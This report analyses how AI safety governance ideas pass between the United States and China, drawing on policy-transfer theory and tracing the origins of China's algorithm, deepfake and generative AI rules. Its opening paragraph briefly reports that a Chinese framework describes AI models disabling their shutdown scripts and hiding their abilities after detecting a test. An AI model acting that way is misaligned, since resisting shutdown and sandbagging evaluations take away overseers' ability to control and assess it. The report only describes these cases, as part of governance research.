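# How AI safety governance ideas move between the United States and China

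## Who could carry an AI safety idea between Washington and Beijing?

AI developers in the United States and regulators in China now both warn that an AI system could escape human control. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, describes models that disabled their shutdown scripts and others that hid their abilities after detecting a test. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that warnings from researchers at the American developer Anthropic drew attention in China the same month, and that policymakers there had already begun preparing for some of the same risks.

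AI safety governance means the rules, tests, documents and organisations through which people try to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. When people in one country draw on knowledge of another country's governance, political scientists call it policy transfer. Similarity alone does not prove that transfer took place. TC260 credited its examples to "industry reports" without naming a company or country, so its drafters may have relied on American research, Chinese research or both. Tracing an idea therefore starts with identifying who in each country was in a position to pick it up and who had the power to make others follow it.

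### What can cross

A risk concept travels most easily, because anyone who reads about it can repeat it. For example, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research academy, has discussed loss of control. According to AI Safety in China, an English-language newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, CAICT rated it "medium-low priority" as a risk that is very severe but unlikely in the near term.

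Tests require more from the receiving side because running them takes access to models, trained staff and a decision about what counts as failure. A document format can keep its headings when it moves between the countries, even if the contents change. The main format here is the frontier safety framework, a developer's written policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards.

When one country borrows an institution from another, it may borrow mostly the name. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had set up. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes it as a network of existing organisations, while the American body is a government office. The network itself tests no models, though several of its members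 do. Binding rules are the hardest to transfer, because only a body with legal authority can adopt them.

### Who decides in China

No single Chinese agency is in charge of AI policy. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues national strategies, which *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) likens to "wish lists". Its 2017 plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 and left others to work out how to reach it. Ministries turn such goals into policy, often without direct input from the top.

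The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the most important ministry-level body. It oversees online content and drafted most of the country's binding AI rules. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. The Ministry of Science and Technology handles research and research ethics, while the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology covers industrial uses and has co-signed many of the CAC's rules. Qiao-Franco and van Beek find that these two ministries generally favour lighter regulation than the CAC does, so a foreign idea that would slow developers down might fare differently depending on which office took it up first. A party commission in which Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, holds a post oversees the CAC, and according to Asia Society, warnings about AI that begin at the CAC are therefore likely to reach the leadership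 quickly.

A general AI law would have to go through the National People's Congress, China's legislature, and that route has been slow. The newsletter AI Safety in China found "no rush" in the 2025 legislative plans. It also noted that the legislature's revision of the Cybersecurity Law later that year added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements.

Much of the detail comes from TC260 instead, which works under the CAC's guidance. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it China's most influential AI standards body. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported that TC260 brought in the China Academy of Cyberspace Research, a technical centre of the CAC, research institutes and companies for the 2026 framework.

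In China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), Alex Colville counted ten companies that had both contributed to China's generative AI standards and signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024. Two scientists who contributed to the standards had also co-written a paper on international AI safety with Sheehan and Singer, who work at an American think tank. Ideas from conversations with foreigners could reach official Chinese standards through such contributors, though the overlap in names does not show that any particular idea did.

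Some academics hold several such posts at once. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University chairs the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance, heads an institute that the Foreign Ministry relies on for advice, and backed the creation of CnAISDA. These roles give Xue access to foreign researchers, diplomats and ministry officials, though none includes the power to issue rules.

### Who decides in the United States

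The White House can direct federal agencies by executive order. A June 2026 order set up a classified process for judging how dangerous the most advanced models are in cyberattacks. It also encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, though they may decline.

The Department of Commerce houses most of the civilian expertise. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing AI risks. NIST also contains the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), known until June 2025 as the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let CAISI evaluate advanced models. CAISI can make recommendations, but it cannot license models or block their release.

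CAISI is also vulnerable to political pressure. Asia Society says the White House forced out a new director, Collin Burns, in April 2026 after four days in the job, and that officials reportedly told the centre in June to pause publication of its evaluation reports. A pause would deprive foreigners of an official account of how Americans test models. Some other tests were never open to foreigners. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, has assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting.

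Congress could turn any of this into law, and it controls the agencies' budgets. According to Asia Society, federal powers to monitor frontier models, evaluate them or control their release were "basically non-existent" in mid-2026. States can pass their own laws where there are no federal ones. In September 2025, California required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks.

AI labs know the most about the models and write their own safety policies. Think tanks have no authority, but on the American side, their staff do much of the reading of Chinese documents.

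In both countries, the people who can test a model usually lack the authority to decide what happens to it, and decision-makers usually cannot test it. Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap" in the context of official talks. The gap also limits the effect of a borrowed idea after it arrives, because an evaluator persuaded by a foreign method still needs someone else's approval to require it.

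### Voluntary and binding documents

A voluntary American document stays voluntary until someone with legal power adopts it. A company that ignores NIST's framework breaks no law. Legislators can copy parts of the framework into a statute, and a customer can write it into a contract, but each is a separate, visible act.

China's formal hierarchy is similar, with laws at the top, followed by State Council regulations and then rules from ministries and the CAC. Pi, Li and Singh (2026) point out in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* that the CAC's rules rank fairly low but still bind companies. Technical standards and guidance rank lower still. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists TC260's 2026 framework among non-mandatory standards.

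Under CAC rules, a company must complete a procedure called filing (*bei'an*) with the regulator before it offers a chatbot or similar service to the Chinese public. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the company must assess its service against TC260's *Basic Requirements* for generative AI during filing and submit the results. TC260 first issued those requirements in February 2024 as a "technical document", which, unlike a standard, doesn't require an open call for drafting organisations. A fuller version became national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in which the "T" marks the standard as recommended.

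Although the standard is only recommended, a company that wants to launch has to deal with it. According to its introduction, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, the standard supports "filing and registration management". Pi and colleagues call it a "de facto compliance benchmark" for large models. Companies that fail to file risk a blocked launch, a forced takedown, fines and, in extreme cases, criminal charges against the individuals responsible. Some app stores now ask for a registration number before they list an app. By November 2025 the register held 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations. For large models the process also includes consultations and testing with local CAC offices, a step for which Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis.

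It is less clear how strictly officials apply all this. Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions. The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) question whether the stricter measures are enforceable while Chinese companies compete so hard and update their models so fast.

Even so, the label on a Chinese document is a poor guide to its force. An idea from a voluntary American guide could become a condition of market entry if TC260 wrote it into a standard that the CAC uses for filing. It is just as easy to overestimate a document's force. TC260's framework warns about loss of control, but companies can legally ignore it. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), called the framework a benchmark that regulators "may follow".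 According to Concordia AI, the first national standards on generative AI dealt more with current harms than with frontier risks. So in 2025, loss of control, the concept Americans would recognise most readily, was in the weaker kind of document.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". Engineers writing in English usually distinguish the two. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) uses a borrowed definition, in which safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings and security concerns the harm that threats in the surroundings may do to the system. When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, English readers could see a shift of mission in the new name, but *anquan* can translate both "safety" in the old name and "security" in the new one.

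Zhao, a computer scientist at Wuhan University, thinks the overlap causes practical problems. Suppose the makers of a self-driving car argue that it is safe because they have a remedy for every hazard they have identified. An attacker then gets past the signature check on a software update and alters how the car perceives the road. This security failure invalidates the safety argument. If the review documents use only the word *anquan*, the reviewers may check the list of hazards and never ask about attackers. Zhao wants Chinese engineers to use a separate word, *anbao* (安保), for security, without changing the titles of existing laws and standards.

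In politics, *anquan* has a broader meaning. Qiao-Franco and van Beek note that in Xi's speeches it also includes national security. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote in commentary quoted by China Daily that an earlier version of TC260's framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. American writers would normally cover those three subjects in separate documents and assign them to different offices.

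Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security" in English, and they choose differently. GB/T 45654 gives its own English title as "Basic security requirements". CSET chose "safety", on the grounds that the standard deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) calls a Chinese think tank's paper an "AI Security White Paper", although the paper's opening pages cite Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and the worries of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, which English speakers would call safety. Counts of how often "AI safety" appears in translated Chinese policy therefore partly reflect translators' habits.

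Shared technical terms can also mislead. Seventeen Chinese companies signed the December 2024 commitments, which promised "AI safety and security" in their English version and mentioned red-teaming, the practice of probing a model with hostile questions. Scott Singer saw in them a "strong similarity" to thinking abroad about catastrophic risks. Colville objected that red-teaming means something different in China's own standard, which calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top of the list. The objection holds for the standard but is weaker against the pledge. A company can test for both political content and help with weapons, and its role in drafting the standard does not show what its staff meant when they signed the pledge. Comparing the harms each side actually tests for would be more informative than comparing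 the terms they use.

### The channels

Ideas can pass between the two countries in six ways. People read and translate each other's documents. Standards bodies study foreign standards and sometimes work on common ones. Companies look at how their rivals test models and write safety policies. International summits bring together officials, scientists and executives from both countries. Experts hold unofficial dialogues, and governments hold official talks.

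Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track I talks involve only governments, as in Geneva in May 2024, when American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Track II talks involve only private experts, and Track 1.5 talks include both officials and private experts. The same person may take part in more than one channel. For example, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who backed CnAISDA, has also signed statements with Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a Track II series. The link is weaker on the American side. According to an Asia Society paper, US officials, including those at CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, even at conferences that both attended.

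People can read the other country's documents without an invitation, but translations can be slow to appear. Chinese authorities issued GB/T 45654 on April 25, 2025, and TC260 posted it online on June 30. It took effect on November 1. CSET dates its English translation of the final text May 28, 2026, thirteen months after the standard was issued, though it had translated a draft earlier. Part of such delays arises in China because the standards body now often holds back publication, according to CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025). TC260 published its framework in Chinese and English together, so English readers did not have to wait for a translation.

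## How can a borrowed policy be told from one invented twice?

A published translation shows that a foreign official could have read a rule, but not that anyone used it. Political scientists were working on this problem long before AI governance existed, mostly by studying pensions, smoking bans and privacy laws. Their work falls into two overlapping bodies of theory.

Researchers who study policy transfer usually follow one policy at a time. Dolowitz and Marsh (2000), in *Learning from abroad*, use "policy transfer" to cover borrowing from past or present political settings, and include institutions and ideas as well as policies. Researchers who study policy diffusion look at many governments at once to see whether a choice by one makes others more or less likely to do the same. Gilardi (2012), in *Methods for the analysis of policy interdependence*, argues that both groups study essentially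 the same phenomenon, the first mainly through case studies and the second mainly through statistics.

Convergence means only that policies have grown more alike. Knill (2005) warns that similar but fairly isolated events in each country can produce it.

### What a borrower can take

Dolowitz and Marsh gave the field its standard questions about policy transfer: who takes part and why, what they take and from where, how completely they take it, and what helps or constrains them. Officials, politicians, companies, consultants and think tanks can all transfer policies. They may transfer a goal, a legal instrument, an institution, an attitude or a lesson about what to avoid. For example, a Chinese official who reads about a failed American rule and decides against adopting it has drawn on foreign knowledge, even though the two countries' policies are no more alike afterwards.

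The scheme has four degrees of transfer. Copying means adopting a policy directly and completely. In emulation, the borrower takes the ideas behind a policy and writes new details. A combination mixes policies from several places. In inspiration, the weakest degree, another country's policy prompts a change, but the result does not draw on that policy.

Suppose an American agency publishes a protocol for testing AI models before release. A Chinese regulator could translate and issue it (copying), keep the principle but devise its own tests (emulation), or combine the American tests with a European reporting requirement (combination). News of the protocol could also prompt the regulator to write a rule about something else (inspiration), but someone comparing the two texts would probably miss the connection.

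Dolowitz and Marsh also describe three ways transfer can lead to failure. In uninformed transfer, the borrower knows too little about how the policy works in its home country. In incomplete transfer, the borrower leaves out something that made the policy succeed there. In inappropriate transfer, the borrower ignores economic, social or political differences between the two places.

A frontier safety framework could fail in any of these ways. A company might copy a rival's list of dangerous capabilities without knowing how the rival decides that a model has one. It might know this but leave out the executive with the power to stop a release. It might also adopt the whole document in a country where a regulator makes the decision that the document assigns to the company's board. Because borrowed policies can fail, a Chinese framework that did little to reduce risk could still have come from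 an American one.

### Why one government follows another

*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) distinguishes four reasons why a policy spreads. The first is learning, which means adopting a policy because it seems to have worked elsewhere. Chinese regulators would be learning, for example, if they required a cyberattack test because an American version had caught a dangerous model.

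In competition, a government responds to the economic effects of other governments' choices. For example, Beijing might loosen its filing procedure for chatbots because American companies were releasing models faster.

Imitation means copying another government in order to resemble it. A country that founded an AI safety institute mainly because the leading countries had one would be imitating them. Shipan and Volden compare this to a child jumping off the garage roof because an older brother did. They contrast it with learning, as when a child avoids a hot burner after watching someone touch it. Many diffusion scholars call imitation "emulation", which is confusing because Dolowitz and Marsh use that word for something else.

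Coercion involves pressure from a more powerful body, as it would if Washington sold advanced chips only to countries that adopted American testing rules.

Shipan and Volden looked for learning, competition, imitation and coercion in the spread of antismoking rules across the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They measured the opportunity to learn by the share of a state's population already living under a local restriction. They measured competition by the total population of nearby cities without the rule, to which a city might lose restaurant customers. They tested for imitation by checking whether the nearest larger city had already adopted the rule, and for coercion by checking for state laws, including those that barred cities from passing their own.

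They found evidence for every mechanism. Imitation faded sooner than the others, and larger cities were better at learning and less likely to imitate.

Statistical measures of policy diffusion are indirect. A city that adopts its larger neighbour's policy may have studied the results first rather than simply copying it. Starke (2013) notes in *Qualitative methods for the study of policy diffusion* that statistical studies usually measure the strength of a channel between governments and infer what passed through it. They also need many cases, and the United States and China are only two. To find out why one followed the other, researchers have to reconstruct individual decisions.

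### Experts and local editors

In the introduction to a special issue of *International Organization*, Haas (1992) argues that policymakers facing technical uncertainty turn to experts, who then influence what the policymakers think their country's interests are.

Haas calls a network of such experts an epistemic community if its members share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. They need not be natural scientists. If members get posts in ministries or international secretariats, their influence can outlast the original uncertainty. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credits an American epistemic community with a key role in creating the international practice of nuclear arms control.

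Scientists from both countries who sign a statement about loss of control probably share a belief about causes, but their signatures do not show that they would accept the same test result as evidence. The signatures are therefore not enough to show that they form an epistemic community. Haas's contributors went further by comparing policy over time, and between countries where the experts were active and countries where they were not.

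John Ikenberry studied the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War and found that experts could agree only on matters removed from political conflict. By that reasoning, AI experts should have more influence over test methods than over chip exports.

Local actors may change a foreign idea considerably to fit their existing beliefs and institutions, which Acharya (2004), in *How Ideas Spread*, calls localization. They may frame it in familiar language, graft it onto a rule they already accept, or prune the parts that do not fit. They may also have gone looking for the idea themselves. Acharya takes the concept of localization from historians of Southeast Asia, some of whom argued that the region's rulers sought out Indian political ideas to strengthen their own authority.

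Acharya's main evidence is a pair of proposals put to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in the 1990s. The first came from the European idea of "common security", which its supporters in Asia recast as "cooperative security". ASEAN responded by starting formal security dialogues among its members and taking a central role in a new security body for the wider region. The second proposal, which would have loosened the group's rule against interfering in members' internal affairs, produced only some weak policy instruments. Acharya attributes the difference to how well local actors could fit each idea to ASEAN's existing beliefs.

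*Neither convergence nor resistance*, a later article about digital policy in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, treats the results of such borrowing as hybrids that range from mainly foreign to mainly local. It applies this scale to technology norms that arrive with Chinese digital projects, so countries can localize Chinese ideas as well as Western ones.

### Galton's problem

In 1889, the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage and descent customs in different societies. Francis Galton objected that the societies might have copied their customs from a single model. In that case, Gilardi explains, what looked like many independent observations would be only one, a difficulty scholars still call Galton's problem.

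Anyone tracing AI policy can also make the opposite mistake of seeing borrowing where there was none. Starke calls it "spurious diffusion" when policies appear to spread from one government to another but have some other explanation.

Engineers in two countries may independently discover the same fault in their models and arrive at the same remedy. Knill lists similar responses to parallel problems first among five causes of policy convergence. The others are imposition by a stronger power, harmonization through international law, regulatory competition, and communication between countries.

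A common cause can also make policies appear together. Shipan and Volden mention a North Carolina law that stopped localities from adopting their own smoking rules but gave them three months to act first. Localities passed 89 regulations in those three months, compared with 16 in total before then. Some may have copied their neighbours, but they all acted at once because of the state's deadline.

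A shared third source is harder to spot. If American and Chinese drafters both worked from a British paper, their documents could match closely even if neither side had read the other's.

Bennett (1991), in *What Is Policy Convergence and What Causes It?*, came to the problem through privacy law. Europe and the United States had developed very similar legal protections for personal data, a case Bennett had covered in an earlier article, "Different Processes, One Result", and Bennett found the existing explanations of convergence inadequate. According to Gilardi's summary of later work, Bennett found that even related reforms spread in different ways. Governments adopted the ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against the state, by drawing lessons from abroad. They used foreign freedom-of-information laws to justify their own, while data-protection laws spread through harmonization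 in international organisations.

### Five tests

According to Starke, case-study researchers deal with these rival explanations by reconstructing a decision step by step (process tracing), comparing cases, and asking what would have happened without the supposed source. Matt Sheehan's method of tracing Chinese AI rules backwards from the final text is a form of process tracing. The three methods lead to five tests for a particular document.

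The first is timing. The supposed source has to predate the borrower's decision, which may come long before the borrower publishes anything. This can rule out a source that came too late, but an earlier date proves little about borrowing by itself.

The second test is documented contact between the borrower and the source. Gilardi takes an example from Kurt Weyland's research on pension reform in Latin America. Before Bolivia privatised its pensions, the finance minister's budget director attended a speech by the architect of Chile's privatisation. In El Salvador, a consultant who had worked on Chile's reform came to help with a smaller project and put that reform on the agenda. Both countries had much less contact with experts from Argentina and Colombia, which had also reformed their pensions. This contrast makes the evidence strong because it favours Chile over other possible sources.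 Contact with a public document is easy to assume, since anyone can download it, and is much weaker evidence of borrowing.

The third sign of borrowing is textual resemblance too specific to be chance. A requirement for "testing" in both rules is weak evidence, but a shared odd number or mistake is hard to explain as coincidence. Gilardi's best example is Venezuela's blacklist of tax havens, which J. C. Sharman studied. The Venezuelan law referred to the wishes of the Mexican legislature and the need to respect the Mexican constitution. Mexico's list had included Venezuela, so by copying it Venezuela blacklisted itself. Few cases are this clear, and localization can remove the evidence, so a lack of resemblance does not rule out transfer.

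The fourth test is whether the drafters acknowledge a source. They know what they used, but they may have reasons to misstate it. They may credit a respected foreign model for prestige, or leave out a rival power's to avoid political trouble. An acknowledgement is therefore stronger evidence when the drafters gain nothing from it. Vague credits, such as TC260's to "industry reports", are little evidence either way.

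The last test is whether the evidence rules out other explanations. A researcher has to look for a common cause, search for earlier documents from third countries, and ask whether the borrower would have adopted the policy anyway. A useful comparison is a country that faced the same problem without the same contacts. If it adopted the same policy, independent invention becomes more likely.

Borrowing is plausible when one policy came after the other and the two sides had been in contact. To show that it happened, a researcher also needs either specific shared text or a credible acknowledgement of the borrowing, along with good reasons to reject other explanations, such as independent invention.

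### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, an American agency publishes a guide in March for testing whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In November, a Chinese standards committee releases a draft with a similar test.

The American guide came out eight months before the committee's cyberattack test, so borrowing is possible. A researcher then finds the committee's project proposal, dated January, which shows that the committee decided to write the test before the guide appeared. The guide therefore cannot explain that decision. The committee could still have borrowed the test's contents from the guide, because it did not start drafting until July.

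The researcher next learns that a committee member attended a workshop in June, heard the guide's lead author speak, and sent colleagues a summary in Chinese. This makes borrowing plausible, but a British speaker presented similar work at the same workshop.

Both texts give a model 40 attempts at a task and classify it as dangerous if it succeeds 17 times. Both also refer readers to an Appendix E that neither document contains. Two committees might well choose 40 attempts independently, but they are very unlikely to choose the same threshold and refer to the same missing appendix. The passages must be related, although the researcher cannot yet say how.

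The committee credits "foreign practice" in an explanatory note, which could mean Britain or the United States, so the note barely changes the conclusion. Then a drafter says in an interview that the committee worked from the American guide. Borrowing from the United States now looks likely, though the drafter could be misremembering or simplifying.

Finally, the researcher checks the rival explanations and finds a British paper from the previous December. It has the 40 attempts and the reference to Appendix E, so the basic design was British, but its threshold is 15. That threshold never changed, and 17 appears first in the American guide, so the Chinese committee most likely took 17 from the Americans. News reports also show that a large cyberattack in December hit the United States and China and prompted both projects.

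The cyberattack, then, was a common cause that led each country to want a test. The design came from Britain and the threshold from the American guide. It is still unclear whether the committee was learning or imitating. If minutes showed that it had tried the threshold on Chinese models before keeping it, that would point to learning.

### Criticisms of the theory

Research on policy transfer tends to favour ideas that were adopted. Acharya complains that scholars of international norms have sought out cases of fundamental change and avoided "the dog who didn't bark". If a Chinese committee discussed an American proposal and dropped it, there may be no public record. A study that starts from finished Chinese rules will probably miss such proposals and make exchange look easier than it is.

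The theory has tools for studying ideas that fail to spread. Acharya paired a success with a near-failure, and Shipan and Volden's data included cities that never adopted a smoking rule. Gilardi (2016) notes that researchers can study how policies are abandoned as well as how they are adopted. For AI, a researcher could list American proposals and check what happened to each in China, though the reasons for a rejection would often remain hidden.

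Another objection is that the theory assumes rational borrowers. *Policy transfer in critical perspective* describes a literature focused on voluntary transfer between developed countries, in which rational political actors examine foreign policies for possible use at home. Real officials may be short of time or want a foreign example to support a decision they have already made.

Defenders can point out that policymakers can imitate a policy without studying its results carefully, and that Weyland's book on the Latin American reforms, *Bounded Rationality and Policy Diffusion*, concerns decision-makers with limited information and attention. *What have we learned from policy transfer research?* (Benson and Jordan, 2011) also found that the field had moved beyond its narrow, state-centred beginnings. Research on epistemic communities has broadened less. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities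 Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that most of it still dealt with groups of scientists and single cases.

Critics also doubt that the mechanisms are as separate as the theory implies. Aydin, in *Understanding how policymakers respond to problems by learning from abroad*, notes that researchers often struggle to tell whether a government learned from a foreign policy, imitated it or adopted it under pressure. Shipan and Volden concede much of this. When one city bans smoking in restaurants, a neighbouring city gets a chance to learn, an economic concern and a model to imitate at the same time. But they argue that distinct categories still help researchers decide what evidence to look for.

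Sybille Münch goes further in work on assisted return programmes for migrants, summarised in Policy & Politics (2026). Münch follows the sequence of actions and interpretations through which people adopt a policy, and rejects both the search for one dominant mechanism and the assumption that policies travel intact. That approach suits AI safety, where a drafter may first hear of a test from a rival company, study it because a regulator is worried, and change its meaning when translating it.

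*Politics, Power and Policy transfer* argues that earlier work also paid too little attention to power, discussing coercion without developing the concept enough. Neither Washington nor Beijing can order the other to adopt a safety rule, but either can limit access to its technology and markets. A company that changes its testing to keep that access may later describe the change as learning.

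## What did China's algorithm, deepfake and generative AI rules take from abroad?

Since 2021 the CAC and its partner ministries have issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI, the labelling of AI-made content and companion chatbots. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has traced the origins of the first two, so they offer the best evidence of what Chinese drafters took from abroad.

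### Working backwards from the finished text

In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) reverse engineers published regulations, breaking each one into its terms, concepts and requirements and then looking for their sources. Unusual terms are easier to trace. "Algorithmic recommendation" (算法推荐) was rare enough in Chinese state newspapers that Sheehan could date when they began criticizing the technology and identify the company they were targeting. Sheehan fills some of the gaps by talking with people who advised the drafters.

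Sheehan arranges the results in a "policy funnel" with four layers. The first, "real-world roots", is the events, technologies and economic conditions that create a demand for policy. The second, Xi Jinping's priorities and Communist Party ideology, affects whether officials see a problem and how they understand it. In the third, the "world of ideas", academics, journalists, think tanks and companies argue over what to do. In the fourth, ministries and party bodies write the rule. Ideas often move back and forth between the layers. Xi does not appear to have personally directed any of the early AI rules.

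Foreign influence can enter this funnel in two places. A foreign product or scandal can create the problem, and a foreign law or proposal can suggest the remedy. Only a borrowed remedy would count as policy transfer, but the two kinds of influence are easy to confuse when Chinese officials read American news about both problems and remedies.

### Recommendation algorithms

The 2021 rule covers software that decides what people see in news apps, video feeds and search results, as well as programs that set prices and assign deliveries. It took effect in March 2022. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) begins its account with Toutiao, a news app from ByteDance, which later created TikTok.

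In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief and would not try to teach users values. The party's main newspaper, the *People's Daily*, answered the same month that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. The newspaper's website ran three articles against recommendation algorithms on consecutive days in September 2017. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

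Several parts of the final rule can be explained without foreign influence. The rule requires companies to "actively transmit positive energy" and to have staff intervene in lists of trending topics. Both requirements had appeared in cruder form in a CAC regulation of December 2019. Late in the process, drafters added a clause against monopolistic uses of algorithms, probably at the request of China's competition regulator, which had by then joined as a co-signatory.

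Sheehan's 2023 paper reports that Chinese analysts had expected to follow the debates on the European Union's AI Act and learn from the result, but the Act moved too slowly and they had to go ahead without it.

### Two provisions and the five tests

The recommendation rule also contains two provisions that have little to do with news. Article 20 protects workers scheduled by algorithms, and another created China's algorithm registry. Sheehan names a likely source for each, so both can be tested on timing, contact, resemblance, acknowledgement and rival explanations.

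The source of Article 20 is a Chinese magazine article, "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System", which *Renwu* published in September 2020. It described riders running red lights, and sometimes dying, to meet the delivery times set by two food-delivery apps. The timing fits, because the CAC's draft came out eleven months later. The CAC also probably knew of the article, because it spread across Chinese social media, which the CAC monitors, and state broadcasters and newspapers took up the cause.

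Article 20 is vaguely worded, but guidance that the CAC and six other agencies had issued in July 2021 followed the magazine article more closely. The agencies told platforms to set delivery times with a "moderate algorithm" and not "the strictest algorithm". Advisers who worked on the CAC's rule told Sheehan that the magazine article and the public anger it caused were the reason for the worker protections. Pressure was already building, as strikes by riders had been increasing before 2020. Still, worker protection lay outside the CAC's usual concerns, and the advisers had no obvious reason to credit a magazine. Article 20 therefore passes the tests for influence, but the source was domestic.

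*Renwu* drew on Chinese sociologists who had spent years surveying riders. Those sociologists cited American academics such as Nick Seaver, who developed the concept of "algorithms as culture". That scholarly concept didn't include a labour rule, and officials would have faced the same deaths and public anger without it.

New York City is the proposed source for the registry. A mayoral order required city agencies to disclose the algorithms they used to make decisions, and the city published a directory of them. One entry describes a "growth model" for assessing teachers, which compares their pupils' results with projections based on prior achievement, economic disadvantage and disability. When the CAC was consulting experts on its rule, one of them pointed to this directory.

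So there was fairly specific contact, but the other tests give little support for borrowing. New York's directory was already public when the CAC consulted its experts, but a Chinese legal academic, Liu Deliang, had called for an algorithm registry in 2016, after a student died following bogus treatment found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. Both registers describe what an algorithm does and sometimes what data it uses, as almost any such register would, but New York's covers government agencies and China's covers companies. No drafter has credited New York, and Sheehan says only that inspiration from there is "possible".

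China's own history of keeping registers is also a strong rival explanation, so the link between New York and the registry as a whole is weak. Chinese authorities have long kept registers of construction projects, books and websites, and the CAC set one up for blockchains in 2019. It did not need New York's example to create one for algorithms. If the New York directory had any effect, it may have been on the public part of the registry. The CAC published short descriptions of registered algorithms in August 2022, and Sheehan notes that earlier Chinese registers had not done this.

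None of the registry's later changes came from New York. At first, companies submitted basic facts, a list of training datasets and a self-assessment of security. After chatbots took off in 2023, officials began accepting a filing only once they were satisfied that the model was safe, which made registration work much like a licence.

### From deepfakes to "deep synthesis"

American influence is easier to see in the 2022 rule on synthetic media, at least at the start. The word "deepfake" came from the username of a user of the American website Reddit who, in late 2017, put famous women's faces onto performers' bodies in pornographic films. The first Chinese state-media article to mention deepfakes, in August 2018, was about a project by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to detect them. Sheehan found that almost every early Chinese state-media article on deepfakes cited American research.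 The sources included New York University, Carnegie itself, and a fake video of Barack Obama made by BuzzFeed with the actor and director Jordan Peele.

This is good evidence that Chinese journalists learned about the danger from Americans, but poor evidence of where the rule came from. The Obama video could alarm a Chinese official, but it contained no legal text to copy, and the pressure to legislate came from incidents in China. In February 2019 a clip went viral in which a user known as "Face Change Bro" had swapped one Chinese actress for another in a 1994 television drama. Two months later a legislative subcommittee proposed a ban on using technical fabrication to violate people's rights to their own likeness. In August a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store. The CAC and two other agencies issued a first regulation that November.

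A Chinese company then changed the term used for deepfakes. In a May 2020 report, the policy institute of Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat and a large entertainment business, called "deepfake" an unscientific name for AI-generated media and proposed "deep synthesis" (深度合成) instead. It also urged governments to be tolerant and not rush into regulation. "Deep synthesis" had never appeared in Chinese state media before the report. In January 2022, the CAC used it in the title of its draft rules.

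Two groups rarely coin the same term by chance, so the name almost certainly came from Tencent, although Sheehan could not find out how it reached the drafters. The episode fits Acharya's idea of localization, because a concern that had arrived with an American name was given a Chinese one that suited a Chinese company. Tencent may have regretted part of the result. Its report had defended the technology by describing many harmless uses, and the CAC's definition covered most of them, including AI-written text.

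The same report included a long section in Chinese summarizing American and European bills against deepfakes. Some of the drafters may well have read it, but Sheehan does not trace any clause of the final rule to those bills.

### Generative AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, five days after Chinese officials signed the deep synthesis rule. The rule already covered software that generates text, but its drafters had been thinking about faked faces and voices. In April 2023 the CAC published a new draft for generative AI. An American product had created the need for the draft, but there was no comparable American law on chatbots to borrow from.

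The draft would have required companies to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data and to ensure that their models' output was "true and accurate". Sheehan doubted that anyone could comply, because chatbots learn from enormous collections of web pages and sometimes invent facts. Scholars, companies and officials spent the next three months arguing over how to keep control of content without stifling a young industry.

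The final measures, issued in July 2023, were much milder than the draft. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, they exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, and they add a section supporting innovation. The accounting firm PwC (2023) describes the changes as a response to feedback and traces Article 3 to China's own Scientific and Technological Progress Law. The Cyberspace Administration of China had issued the draft alone, but the heads of seven bodies signed its final *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The seven included the country's main economic planning agency and the science and industry ministries, both of which tend to favour lighter regulation. Bargaining among these bodies could explain much of the softening, though no account of their discussions is public.

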